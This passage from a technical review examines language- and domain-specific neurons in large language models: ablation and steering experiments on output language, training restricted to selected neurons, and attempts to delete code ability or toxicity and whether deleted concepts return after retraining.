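Zhou and colleagues zeroed much larger sets, the top 10 percent of expert neurons in each layer for each kind of text. With the code set zeroed, no model solved more than 0.4 percent of the problems in two programming tests. With either of two maths sets zeroed, no model scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. Zeroing medical sets lowered PubMedQA scores by 4.8 to 38.0 points in the five models other than Qwen1.5-MoE. Zeroing a random 10 percent never lowered a score by more than 15.9 points on any test, so the choice of neurons mattered.

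However, they tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the set they had switched off, so the experiment can't show whether a model without its top maths neurons could still write a program or answer a medical question. They also kept neurons in the sets that ranked highly for several kinds of text. In slightly smaller sets of 6.25 percent, only 28 to 40 percent of a set's neurons belonged to no other set, so zeroing 10 percent could do broad damage. A score of zero on a programming or maths test is also weak evidence that the model lost that subject in particular, because a model that can't write coherently fails both tests.

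Their design does give a useful comparison of formats, because for most kinds of content they identified one set of neurons from multiple-choice questions and another from ordinary text and written answers. The table shows accuracy on C-Eval, the Chinese multiple-choice exam, with each Chinese set switched off.

| Model | Intact | Written-text set off | Multiple-choice set off |
|---|---|---|---|
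| Qwen3-30B | 83.4 | 29.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.4 | 76.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 83.6 | 76.4 | 40.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.2 | 46.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 76.3 | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| OLMoE | 37.4 | 24.1 | 24.2 |

In the two 35B models, switching off the neurons for written Chinese lowered the score by 7 to 8 points, while switching off those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it by 44 to 47. Someone who had tested only the second set could easily have called its neurons "Chinese neurons". Format may not be the only cause of the difference, because the multiple-choice questions, taken from C-Eval and a similar exam, also matched the test in topic. In three other models, switching off either set brought the score close to the level of guessing.

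Zhou and colleagues also measured how many top neurons different text samples share. The table gives averages over the six models and four set sizes, from 1 to 12.5 percent.

| What the two samples share | Percent of neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Content and format (multiple choice) | 67 |
| Content and format (writing) | 61 |
| Content only | 35 |
| Format only (multiple choice) | 21 |
| Format only (writing) | 15 |
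| Expected by chance | 6 |

Changing the format while keeping the content cuts the overlap almost in half, so many "medical" neurons found with a single multiple-choice test are likely to depend on the format. Changing the content while keeping the format lowers the overlap even more, so format alone can't explain the overlap.

These averages include Chinese and code, which probably differ from English chat more than medicine does. But when each set held 6.25 percent of the neurons, the two medical formats shared 41 to 52 percent of their neurons in five of the six models, more than any other pair of different sample types. This overlap is the best sign so far of neurons that respond to medicine across formats, but it doesn't show that the models depend on those neurons for medicine.

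### How both sides could be right

A subject may consist of many small topics, each with its own neurons. Suppose medicine had 100 topics with 50 neurons each, and each question involved one topic. If a neuron's activation averaged 2.0 on the 1 percent of medical questions about its topic and 0.2 on everything else, it would average 0.218 on medicine and 0.2 on each of three other subjects. Medicine's share of the four averages would be 0.27, barely above the 0.25 of a neuron with no preference. Yet zeroing all 5,000 neurons could ruin the model's performance on medicine but not on the other subjects. The null result of Armstrong and colleagues would then be correct for single neurons, even though medicine depended on a separate group of them.

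Scores also differ in which tokens they cover. The share score averages over every token of the question, most of which are ordinary English. Han and colleagues measured activations only at the last token before the answer, where the result of the model's reasoning must be available. A neuron that helps to choose between two answers at that token could barely change an average over 50 tokens.

The comparison used to select neurons matters just as much. Armstrong and colleagues compared subjects with each other, which penalizes any neuron shared by two subjects. Onami and colleagues first selected neurons for each task separately, so neurons for reading the question and giving the answer could enter every set. Comparing minimal pairs removes most of those neurons, but also any that respond to the subject as a whole, because both prompts in a pair are about the same subject.

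Models seem to use partly different neurons for different subjects. The evidence is strongest for narrow skills and still weak for law and medicine. None of these studies has shown that switching off a set of neurons harms performance on one subject in several formats without affecting other subjects in the same formats.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would vary subject and format separately. It could cover medicine, law, physics and history, all in English, and present each fact (for example, that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy) in three formats: a four-option question, an open question and a sentence to complete. Researchers would use half of the facts to select a set of neurons for each combination of subject and format, then use the other half to test all 12 sets on every combination.

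The table shows what to expect from a set chosen on medical multiple-choice questions. The numbers are made-up falls in accuracy, in points.

| Test | Neurons serve medicine | Neurons serve multiple choice | Neurons serve both subjects and formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, multiple choice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Medicine, open question | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Law, multiple choice | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Law, open question | 0 | 0 | 20 |

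Real results would probably show a mixture of subject and format effects. The subject effect is the difference between medicine and law, averaged over the formats, and the format effect is the difference between formats, averaged over the subjects. With 500 questions in each combination of subject and format, the difference between two combinations would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could easily detect a subject effect of 10 points.

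Researchers should grade every format by comparing the probabilities of the same four candidate answers. Guessing then gives 25 percent, and a model that stops replying with a letter doesn't automatically score zero. They should separately report how often the model gives a valid answer when it writes freely. They should also include the usual random controls and measure the loss on ordinary English text to catch general damage.

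Since selectivity depends on the scoring method and the number of neurons selected, the experiment should use at least the share score and a gradient-based score, and test sets of 0.1 to 2 percent of neurons. It should also divide medicine into parts such as anatomy and pharmacology. If switching off the anatomy neurons left performance on pharmacology intact, the "medicine" neurons would be several groups rather than one.

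Zhou and colleagues already have sets for chat, maths and medicine in two formats. An easier first step would be to run each damaged model on all of their tests, not only the matching ones, to get the missing off-target scores.

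## Steering the output language and helping weaker languages

Researchers have also tried steering, the opposite of ablation. They raise the activations of a language's neurons while the model runs, to make it write in that language or become better at it. Steering can change the output language, most clearly when the prompt doesn't say which language to use. When the prompt does name the language, steering adds little and often makes the text worse. There is only weak evidence that steering improves a model's ability in a language.

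### Ways to change an activation

Steering starts from a set of neurons for the target language and a record of how active each one usually is on text in that language. While the model runs, the researchers override those neurons' activations using one of these rules:

replace: a ← m

add: a ← a + m

add a difference: a ← a + (m − m′)

multiply: a ← k × a

Here a is the neuron's current activation, m is its average in the target language, and m′ is its average in one or more other languages. Tang and colleagues replace the activation with the average, while Kojima and colleagues replace it with the median over texts in the target language. Gurgurov and colleagues add the average to the activation. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) describes the difference rule with English as the other language, and a cruder rule that adds 1 to the activation of every selected neuron.

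Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2.0 on French text and −0.1 on English text. The table shows what each rule does at a token where the neuron's activation is −0.1 and at one where it is 3.0.

| Rule | −0.1 becomes | 3.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Add | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Add the difference from English | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Multiply by 3 | −0.3 | 9.0 |

Replacement erases the differences in a neuron's activation between tokens, which may carry information about more than the language. Addition keeps these differences, but once the model is writing French and the neuron fires anyway, it raises the activation far above its normal level. Multiplication can't activate a neuron whose activation is zero, so it is mainly used with k = 0, to switch off the neurons of the language the model would otherwise write in.

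Many studies switch off source-language neurons and raise the activations of target-language neurons at the same time. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* mean-ablates the source neurons and sets the target neurons to their average activation for the target language. A neuron in both sets gets the target value.

### Early results in base models

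Kojima and colleagues first had models generate 100 texts per language without a prompt, then used fastText, a language identification program, to count how many were in the target language. Averaged over six languages, holding 2,000 neurons at fixed values raised this share from 9.3 to 88.3 percent in XGLM-564M, but only from 14.5 to 35.7 percent in Llama-2 7B. The Llama-2 averages include English, which the model produced 83 percent of the time without the intervention. Across the other five languages, the average share rose from 0.8 to 25 percent, reaching 50 percent for Chinese but only 7 percent for French.

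Llama-2's training data was almost 90 percent English and at most 0.2 percent each of the other five languages, while XGLM's was 49 percent English and 4 to 8 percent each of the others. The intervention also fixed a smaller share of Llama-2's neurons. By Kojima and colleagues' count, 2,000 neurons are 0.15 percent of Llama-2 7B and 0.9 percent of XGLM-564M. Fixing more neurons might have helped, but only up to a point. When they fixed more than about 10,000 Spanish neurons in XGLM-564M, the text deteriorated and fastText no longer classified it as Spanish.

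Text in the right language can still be useless. One of the Spanish texts that Kojima and colleagues print is a list of South American countries, several of them repeated. In the translation test that didn't name a target language, setting the German neurons in BLOOM to fixed values raised the share of German answers from 0 to 56 percent, but the BLEU score stayed at 1.3. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch".

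Tang and colleagues tried steering on a more practical problem. Llama-2 70B, a base model, often answered in a different language from the question. They raised each neuron of the question's language to its average activation in that language. In the results below, the first two columns show the share of answers in the right language, and the last two show GPT-4's grades out of 10.

| Language | Right language, normal | Right language, steered | Grade, normal | Grade, steered |
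|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.87 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 0.73 | 0.90 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The effect on language is large. Only Spanish improved in quality by clearly more than the 0.26 points that switching off random neurons could cause in the same test, though Tang and colleagues call the improvement in quality remarkable. It is still good that the grades held up. Llama-2 had been answering most of the Indonesian questions in another language, and switching those answers to Indonesian, in which it is presumably weaker than in English, did not lower the average grade.

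Tang and colleagues also show one example of steering between languages. They asked a question in Spanish, switched off the Spanish neurons and raised the activation of the Chinese ones. The model answered fluently in Chinese, except that its first word was the English "Time".

### Addition against replacement

Gurgurov and colleagues compared the rules in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They translated six short questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Where are you from?", into 21 languages and tried to make the model answer each one in every other language. The table gives the percentage of answers that fastText identified as being in the target language when steering used the 1 or 5 percent of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores.

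| Rule | Target raised, 1 percent | Target raised, 5 percent | Source also off, 1 percent | Source also off, 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 30.5 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 55.4 |
| Replace with the average | 23.1 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| Add a difference of averages | 28.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 51.2 |

Switching off the source language's neurons improved results in every case, by 10 to 14 points. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier languages to steer the output toward, while steering often failed for languages that were probably less common in the model's training data.

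Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works best because it disturbs the model's internal representations less. That could explain why it works better than replacement, but adding a difference preserves just as much of the variation between tokens and still did worse than adding the average. The size of the change may also matter. Their difference rule adds a neuron's average on the target language minus its average over all 20 other languages. If a neuron averages 1.0 on Swedish and 0.4 on the others, addition raises it by 1.0 and the difference rule by only 0.6. *Neural FOXP2* argues that a fair comparison must keep the intervention's strength fixed. Scaling all the rules to produce the same average change would show whether addition itself has any advantage.

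The test is also narrow. Its six questions call for only a few words, it had no control with random neurons, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to check the answers' quality.

Their difference rule also seems to have covered only the selected neurons, since the results change with the size of the set. The more common version does not use neurons. It takes the average residual stream on target-language text, subtracts the average on other text, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. *LangFIR* (2026), a study of steering with features from sparse autoencoders, reports that this simple method consistently beat more complex ones in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a standard test for language steering. Anyone who proposes a neuron method should therefore compare it with a residual-stream vector as well as other neuron methods.

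### A steering score that is easy to satisfy

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports much higher success rates. It covers 18 languages and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families, the last of which focuses on Southeast Asian languages. To compare rules, it gives the three smaller models incomplete factual sentences in one language and raises the neurons of another. Its Language Steering Shift (LSS) is based on the probabilities of the right answer in both languages:

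gap = ln p(answer in target language) − ln p(answer in source language)

LSS = share of sentences for which steering increases the gap

The best rule replaced each neuron's activation with its highest average activation in any sentence of target-language text, which gave an average LSS of 92 percent. Using the median of the sentence averages instead gave 91 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

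A sentence can count as a success in these figures even if the model still answers in the wrong language, so 92 percent is not the share of answers given in the target language. Suppose a model gives the Indonesian name for Ireland a probability of 0.6 and the French name 0.0001. If steering raises the French name to 0.0002 and leaves the Indonesian one unchanged, the log-probability gap shifts by 0.69 in favor of French and the sentence counts as a success, although the model will almost certainly still answer in Indonesian.

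Steering that moved the probabilities at random would give an LSS of about 50 percent. Steering from Indonesian to Malay scored 48 percent in Qwen and 57 percent in Gemma, so it may have had hardly any effect in those models. The LSS can also show a shift toward a language when researchers try to switch off its neurons. Setting Gemma's English neurons to zero during Indonesian text gave an LSS of 100 percent for English. Perhaps those neurons are usually slightly negative on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raised their values.

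The score is more useful for showing which rules fail. One rule set each neuron to its highest activation in the current sentence, instead of a value recorded on target-language text. When steering Qwen from Indonesian to Tamil, this rule scored 1 percent, compared with 100 percent for the recorded value. Tamil neurons presumably activate weakly on Indonesian text, so even their highest activation in an Indonesian sentence is low.

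The effect also depends on which layer the neurons are in. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, raising neuron activations in one layer at a time worked best in layer 19 and worst in layer 10. Raising them in most middle layers had little effect.

### When the prompt already names the language

In the experiments so far, the model was usually not told which language to write in, but a user can simply ask for German, for example. Two of the studies tested translation from English both with and without naming the target language, which allows a direct comparison between steering and instruction. The table gives BLEU scores.

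| Model and target language | Neither | Steering only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, Japanese | 0.3 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Indonesian | 0.5 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |

The Llama-2 results are from Kojima and colleagues and the others from the amplification study. Steering alone can recover much of what an instruction provides, but the instruction does better in every row. Adding steering to the instruction usually makes the translation worse. When the prompt named German, holding the German neurons at fixed values raised the share of German answers in Llama-2 only from 96 to 99 percent and lowered the BLEU score by more than eight points.

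Across the amplification study, steering lowered the score in 66 of the 96 model-language combinations where the prompt named the target, though many of these changes were small.

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, ran the most realistic test. They told four instruction-tuned models, in English, which language to write in. The tasks were answering general questions and summarizing news articles, in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian. They chose neurons by average precision and steered them as Kojima and colleagues had done. The table shows the percentage of answers in the wrong language before and after steering, for the two languages where the problem was expected to be worst.

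| Model | Questions, Japanese | Questions, Chinese | Summaries, Japanese | Summaries, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 28 → 22 | 43 → 30 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 19 → 16 | 44 → 36 | 4 → 10 | 18 → 31 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 7 → 2 | 14 → 7 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 8 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 72 → 25 | 6 → 10 | 85 → 46 | 84 → 83 |

Xie and colleagues report that steering reduced wrong-language output by an average of 0.83 percent. Their detailed results give a larger average, about 2.5 percentage points over all 48 combinations of model, language and task. Most of that comes from the two results for BLOOMZ in Japanese, and without them the average is 0.8 points. Steering reduced wrong-language output more for questions (4.5 points) than for summaries (0.5 points).

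Even with BLOOMZ, steering mostly helped the model answer in the right language. On Japanese questions, its score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.02 to 0.05. Llama-3 scored 0.14 without steering.

### Why the results differ so much

The gap is partly due to the models having different amounts of room to improve. Llama-3 8B Instruct used the wrong language in only 2.6 percent of its answers across the six languages and two tasks, so perfect steering could have gained at most 2.6 points, while Llama-2 70B in Tang and colleagues' test answered 60 percent of the Indonesian questions in the wrong language.

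Llama-2 7B Chat wrote all of its Japanese and Chinese summaries in the wrong language despite an explicit instruction, and steering corrected only 1 or 2 percent of them. Lack of room for improvement can't explain this result. Xie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that instruction tuning on English alone strengthens a model's bias toward English. Steering 2,000 neurons may be too weak to overcome that bias.

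Their analysis of token probabilities supports this. Steering usually raised Japanese tokens in the model's ranking, but seldom to first place. Suppose an English token has a probability of 0.6 and the best Japanese one rises from 0.05 to 0.3. The model always chose the most probable token in this test, so it would still write English. Under LSS, the same change would count as a success, which helps explain why one study reported 92 percent and another almost no improvement.

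Xie and colleagues suggest combining steering with other ways of choosing tokens, such as sampling at a higher temperature, which selects less probable tokens more often. This doesn't seem very promising, since they also cite evidence that higher temperatures make models mix up languages more often.

Switching off the source language helped in experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues, but not in most of those by Xie and colleagues. They zeroed the English neurons while raising target-language neurons that did not overlap with them, and in most cases the results got worse. One possible reason is that half of the neurons their method picks for English tend to be less active on English than on other languages, so setting them to zero doesn't necessarily push the model away from English.

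Steering also changes the meaning of the model's answers. Xie and colleagues compared answers before and after the intervention and found substantial changes in meaning in more than 90 percent of cases, whether or not the language had changed. Of Llama-3's answers to Japanese questions, 19 percent moved closer to the reference answer and 18 percent moved further away.

We should expect some of this change from any intervention, because a model that always picks the most probable token will continue differently once one token changes, even if both answers are equally good. Xie and colleagues did not test random neurons as a control, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the language neurons in particular. But BLEU falls when the prompt names the target language, which suggests that some of the change is real harm.

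### Can raising the neurons improve a weaker language?

Steering could help a model that is bad at Swahili because it answers in English, but raising the activations of existing neurons can't supply Swahili words the model doesn't know. The translation results fit this. When the target language wasn't named, steering raised SeaLLMs-v3 7B's score in Indonesian by 26 BLEU points, but no model gained more than 1.6 points in Swahili or 0.4 in Quechua.

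The amplification study also tested the six models on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require writing in the target language. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, when the amplified neurons belong to the language of the test and when they belong to another language.

| Test | Same language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (regional knowledge) | +0.5 | −0.3 |
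| XWinograd (common sense) | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | −0.1 | −3.3 |

Raising the activation of a language's own neurons had almost no effect on average. A few languages gained up to 10 percent, but with so many combinations of model, task and language, some large gains would appear by chance.

Mondal and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned models on English examples of each task and then replaced the activations of the target language's neurons. In their main results, the largest gain on XNLI across Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu was 0.6 points.

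The reported overall gains are less than one point, but the results on XQuAD vary more than this suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting one group of Chinese neurons to their average values for Chinese raised the share of exactly correct answers from 56 to 61 percent. Doing the same to the Chinese neurons identified with LAPE lowered it to 10 percent. The word-overlap score fell less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so the model often still found roughly the right part of the passage but did not return exactly the right words. Because the results vary so much, a few gains of several points are not good evidence that the method works.

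Gurgurov and colleagues report better results than Mondal and colleagues. They added target-language averages in base models that had not been trained on the tasks, and found mostly neutral effects or modest improvements, with gains of up to 10 to 20 percent. They suggest that they did better because they used more languages, addition instead of replacement, and models without task training.

The lack of task training seems the most likely explanation, but that doesn't strengthen the case for the neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues' models were very weak on some tasks to begin with. On XNLI, which has three options, Mistral Nemo scored 33 to 35 percent in every language, which is about chance. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29 percent in Hindi and 13 percent in Urdu, probably because it often gave no valid answer. Mondal and colleagues' task-trained models scored 67 to 80 percent in the languages they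 tested.

Hindi and Urdu then gained from raising the activations of almost any language's neurons, including those of unrelated languages. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that those neurons may have several functions. A simpler explanation is that many different disturbances can make a model give valid answers more often. Counting valid answers separately and adding a control with random neurons would help decide between these explanations. Another useful test would be to apply Gurgurov and colleagues' addition rule to Mondal and colleagues' trained models, where answer format should be less of a problem.

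### Training only the language's neurons

Fine-tuning can in principle teach a model something new. Zhao and colleagues trained only the neurons they had identified for one language, including those in attention, in the base version of Mistral-7B to predict Wikipedia text in that language. With 400 documents per language, scores rose by an average of 3.6 points across four tasks in German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The gains were 4.4 points on reading questions, 4.3 on common sense, 3.4 on maths and 2.3 on summaries.

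They also tried four languages in which the model was weaker. The table gives average scores over the four tasks. The English scores are from the same models, none of which was trained on English text.

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Thai | Arabic | Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| Random | 32.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| The language's own | 34.9 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 44.6 |

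The four weaker languages gained 2.2 points on average (the paper's abstract says 2.3), while English gained 3.5. Zhao and colleagues take the English gain as evidence that different languages have clearly separated neurons, but it seems to suggest the opposite. If training the Thai neurons on Thai text helps English at least as much as Thai, those neurons probably do something that both languages use, and the selection method allows such shared neurons to be chosen.

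Training random neurons is a useful control but may be too easy to beat. Many random neurons contribute little to the output, so training them for a short time changes little. A stricter control would train the German neurons on Thai text. If Thai improved just as much, the benefit would come from training important neurons rather than Thai ones.

The amount of text also matters. Zhao and colleagues tried 100, 200, 400 and 800 documents, and got worse results with 800 than with 400. They think the model began to overfit to Wikipedia. If they chose 400 based on the same test scores they report, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

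Mondal and colleagues also trained selected neurons and found no benefit. They used LoRA with a mask, so that the update to the feed-forward weights was zero except at the chosen neurons:

W ← W + M ⊗ (BA)

Here B and A are the small matrices that LoRA trains, and M contains a 1 for each weight in the chosen neurons and a 0 for all others. The experiments covered the neurons for English, for the target language and for both. XNLI scores in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu stayed within 0.4 points of the model without this extra training, and random neurons gave similar results.

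The two studies differ in ways that could easily account for this:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Mondal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Documents in the target language | English examples of the task |
| Neurons | Important for the language, often shared, some in attention | Selected by LAPE in the feed-forward blocks |
| Other weights trained | None | Attention and the output classifier |
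| Comparison | Untrained base model | Model already trained on the task |

The training text is probably the most important difference. Mondal and colleagues wanted to see whether ability would transfer from English, so they trained the Vietnamese neurons without any Vietnamese text. There is little reason to expect the neurons to learn Vietnamese that way. They also trained attention in every condition, which may have been enough to learn the task. The learning rate for XNLI, one millionth, is very low for LoRA, so the neurons' weights may hardly have changed.

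These results are consistent with each other. Brief training on target-language text may help, while training the same kind of neurons on English task examples probably doesn't. Neither study shows that the neurons need to be specific to the language. An experiment could separate these possibilities by training both sets of neurons on both kinds of text and comparing the results with ordinary LoRA on the same documents.

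### When to try steering

Most users should start by naming the language in the prompt. This takes little effort, works with closed models and gave better translations than steering in every comparison above. If the model still answers in the wrong language, adding a few examples of correct answers is worth trying next. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which both examples and multilingual instruction tuning reduced the problem.

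Neuron steering makes most sense for a base model that doesn't follow instructions reliably, or for an application where the prompt has to stay fixed. It requires access to the model's activations, and the target should be a language the model can already write well. Steering is also a reasonable research tool for testing whether a set of neurons affects the choice of language.

Anyone who does steer with neurons should raise the activation of the target language's neurons only when needed. One way is to let the model answer normally, check the language automatically, and steer a second attempt only if the first was in the wrong language. This leaves answers already in the right language unchanged, which matters because Xie and colleagues found that steering sometimes increased wrong-language output. Steering should use the lowest strength that works, and should be compared first with adding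 a vector to the residual stream.

Evaluations of steering should check more than the output's language. Kojima and colleagues accepted a text if fastText gave the target language a probability above 0.5, while the distribution-aware study required at least 0.98. A strict threshold catches more mixed answers, but even a perfect score does not show that the answer is correct. Checking correctness requires comparing steered answers with those the model gives in the right language after a plain instruction.

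Training on text in a weaker language is a more promising way to improve a model's performance in that language than raising activations. Restricting the training to language neurons is worth testing if there is little text or if performance in other languages must not drop. The baseline should be ordinary LoRA with the same text and a similar number of trainable weights.

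## Removing a language or a domain

When a model stops writing Chinese after an ablation, it may have lost the language, or it may still know Chinese and merely fail to produce it. Losing the ability is removal, while failing to produce the output is suppression. The difference matters most to developers who want to take a dangerous skill out of a model before releasing it, since users may find ways around suppression. A rise in loss on Chinese text can't distinguish the two, but four tests can help:

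1. See whether the model still understands the language, for example by asking it to translate from Chinese into English.
2. Ask for the same knowledge in another language.
3. Repeat the test with other prompts and formats, since a model that fails one kind of question may still answer another.
4. Retrain the model briefly on the missing language or domain and measure how quickly the ability returns.

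### Understanding a language the model no longer writes

The Everest answer that Tang and colleagues got from Llama-2 70B looks like suppression. Normally, the model answered in Simplified Chinese that it was a climber on the summit and felt very excited and proud. With the Simplified Chinese neurons off, it gave almost the same answer in Traditional characters, now "very excited and gratified", and repeated its opening sentence in English. It had evidently interpreted the question correctly, and it could still express the content in another script and another language. But this is weak evidence about knowledge, and a factual question would be a better test, because the opening sentence only restates the question and a climber's excitement is easy to guess.

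Their example of steering from Spanish to Chinese also tests whether the model can understand Spanish without its Spanish neurons. Asked in Spanish how to improve one's time management, it gave relevant tips in Chinese, such as making a daily plan and setting goals. So it could still understand the question, perhaps with help from neurons for related languages, since the French for "time management" is very similar to the Spanish.

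Larger tests also suggest that models often still understand a language after its neurons are switched off. Switching off LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered reading scores much less than we would expect from the rise in perplexity, and Zhao and colleagues found that late-layer neurons mattered far less than early-layer ones for reading in languages other than English. In recent models, most of the neurons researchers identify for a language are in late layers, so we should expect switching them off to harm writing more than understanding. Translating in both directions would test this. If the model could still translate from Japanese but not into it, it would have lost mainly the ability to write Japanese.

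### Falling back to another language

Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 70 questions in English while suppressing the neurons of more and more languages. The table shows which languages the answers switched to.

| Languages suppressed | Languages of the answers |
|---|---|
| English | Some in Spanish, French or Russian |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
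| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

They describe this as an internal "fallback" mechanism, but it need not be a separate one. Suppose a model answers in English with probability 0.90, in Spanish with 0.06 and in Russian with 0.04. If an intervention rules out English and keeps the ratio between the other two, Spanish rises to 0.6 and Russian to 0.4, though the model may still understand English perfectly.

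Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French even after the researchers suppressed those languages. The effect therefore depended on the question, and a test with only a few prompts could have missed that variation. Format can also matter, as it did for the Chinese neurons that Zhou and colleagues studied.

The suppression in this experiment was also stronger than ordinary ablation. Setting the neurons to zero didn't produce the effect, so Gurgurov and colleagues set them to −1, or to −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, where even −2 was not enough. They describe intervening after the activation function, SiLU, whose output never falls below about −0.28, so the neurons would never reach these values on their own. A neuron held at −1 pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from when it is active. The experiment is therefore closer to steering the model away from English than to removing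 the neurons' contribution, and it doesn't show that the model needs them to write English.

### Deleting the neurons for code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to delete programming ability from OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, four families of models with up to about seven billion parameters. They set the neurons' weights to zero, so the change lasts unless someone retrains the model. They scored each neuron by

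score = average size of activation on code / (average size on other text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With only two kinds of text, this gives practically the same ranking as Armstrong and colleagues' share score. A neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.3 on other text has a score of 3 and a code share of 0.75, and a neuron with a higher score also has a higher share.

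The code came from GitHub and covered many programming languages. The other text came from the Pile, a large general collection, without its GitHub files. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because another part of a network sometimes takes over the work of a deleted part. No feed-forward neurons are left after 50 steps, so the important result is how much of each ability the model loses along the way.

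In the largest OPT model, when next-token accuracy on code fell by about 35 percent of its original value, accuracy on other text fell by 5 percent. When accuracy on code fell by about 80 percent, accuracy on other text fell by 20 percent. The intact 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model predicts 70 percent of code tokens and 51 percent of other tokens correctly, so relative drops of 80 and 20 percent would leave it at about 14 and 41 percent. In the largest model, when perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on other text doubled, which correspond to increases in loss of 4.2 and 0.7 nats. The deletion is clearly selective, but losing a fifth of the correct predictions on other text is also considerable general damage.

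Pochinkov and Schoots found Python harder to separate from other programming languages than code from ordinary text. The results also varied by model. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and on other text was 59.6 when they deleted feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they deleted attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. They suggest that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made OPT's feed-forward neurons more specialized. Pythia's developers didn't use dropout. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, so a fair test would train the same model with and without dropout.

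Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove toxic language from Llama-2 7B. Deleting 0.5 percent of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5 percent of the attention neurons lowered the share of toxic texts from 1.5 percent to zero, while the MMLU score fell only from 33.6 to 33.0. However, all 1,000 texts started from the same short prompt, so this doesn't show that the model would avoid toxic language with other prompts. After a second deletion of the same size, the MMLU score fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that they deleted a few very active neurons that affect the whole network. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by exempting the most active 0.1 percent of neurons from deletion, which seems a sensible precaution for any deletion.

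Pochinkov and Schoots think their method is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but their results don't show which it does. They leave it to future work to find out whether deleting the code neurons removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. One could test this by asking the damaged model, in plain English, how a sorting algorithm works. They also didn't measure how quickly retraining would restore the ability, because of the cost.

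### How quickly a deleted concept returns

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the retraining test on three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first trained the models to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They then ranked all neurons by how differently each one responds to place names and to other words, and deleted the top half. They then retrained each model on the original task.

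The table gives F1 scores for all types of names. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true names it finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which has about 15,000 sentences.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
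| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs, even though half of its neurons were gone. If someone deletes neurons from a model and publishes the weights, others with suitable training data could probably restore the lost ability.

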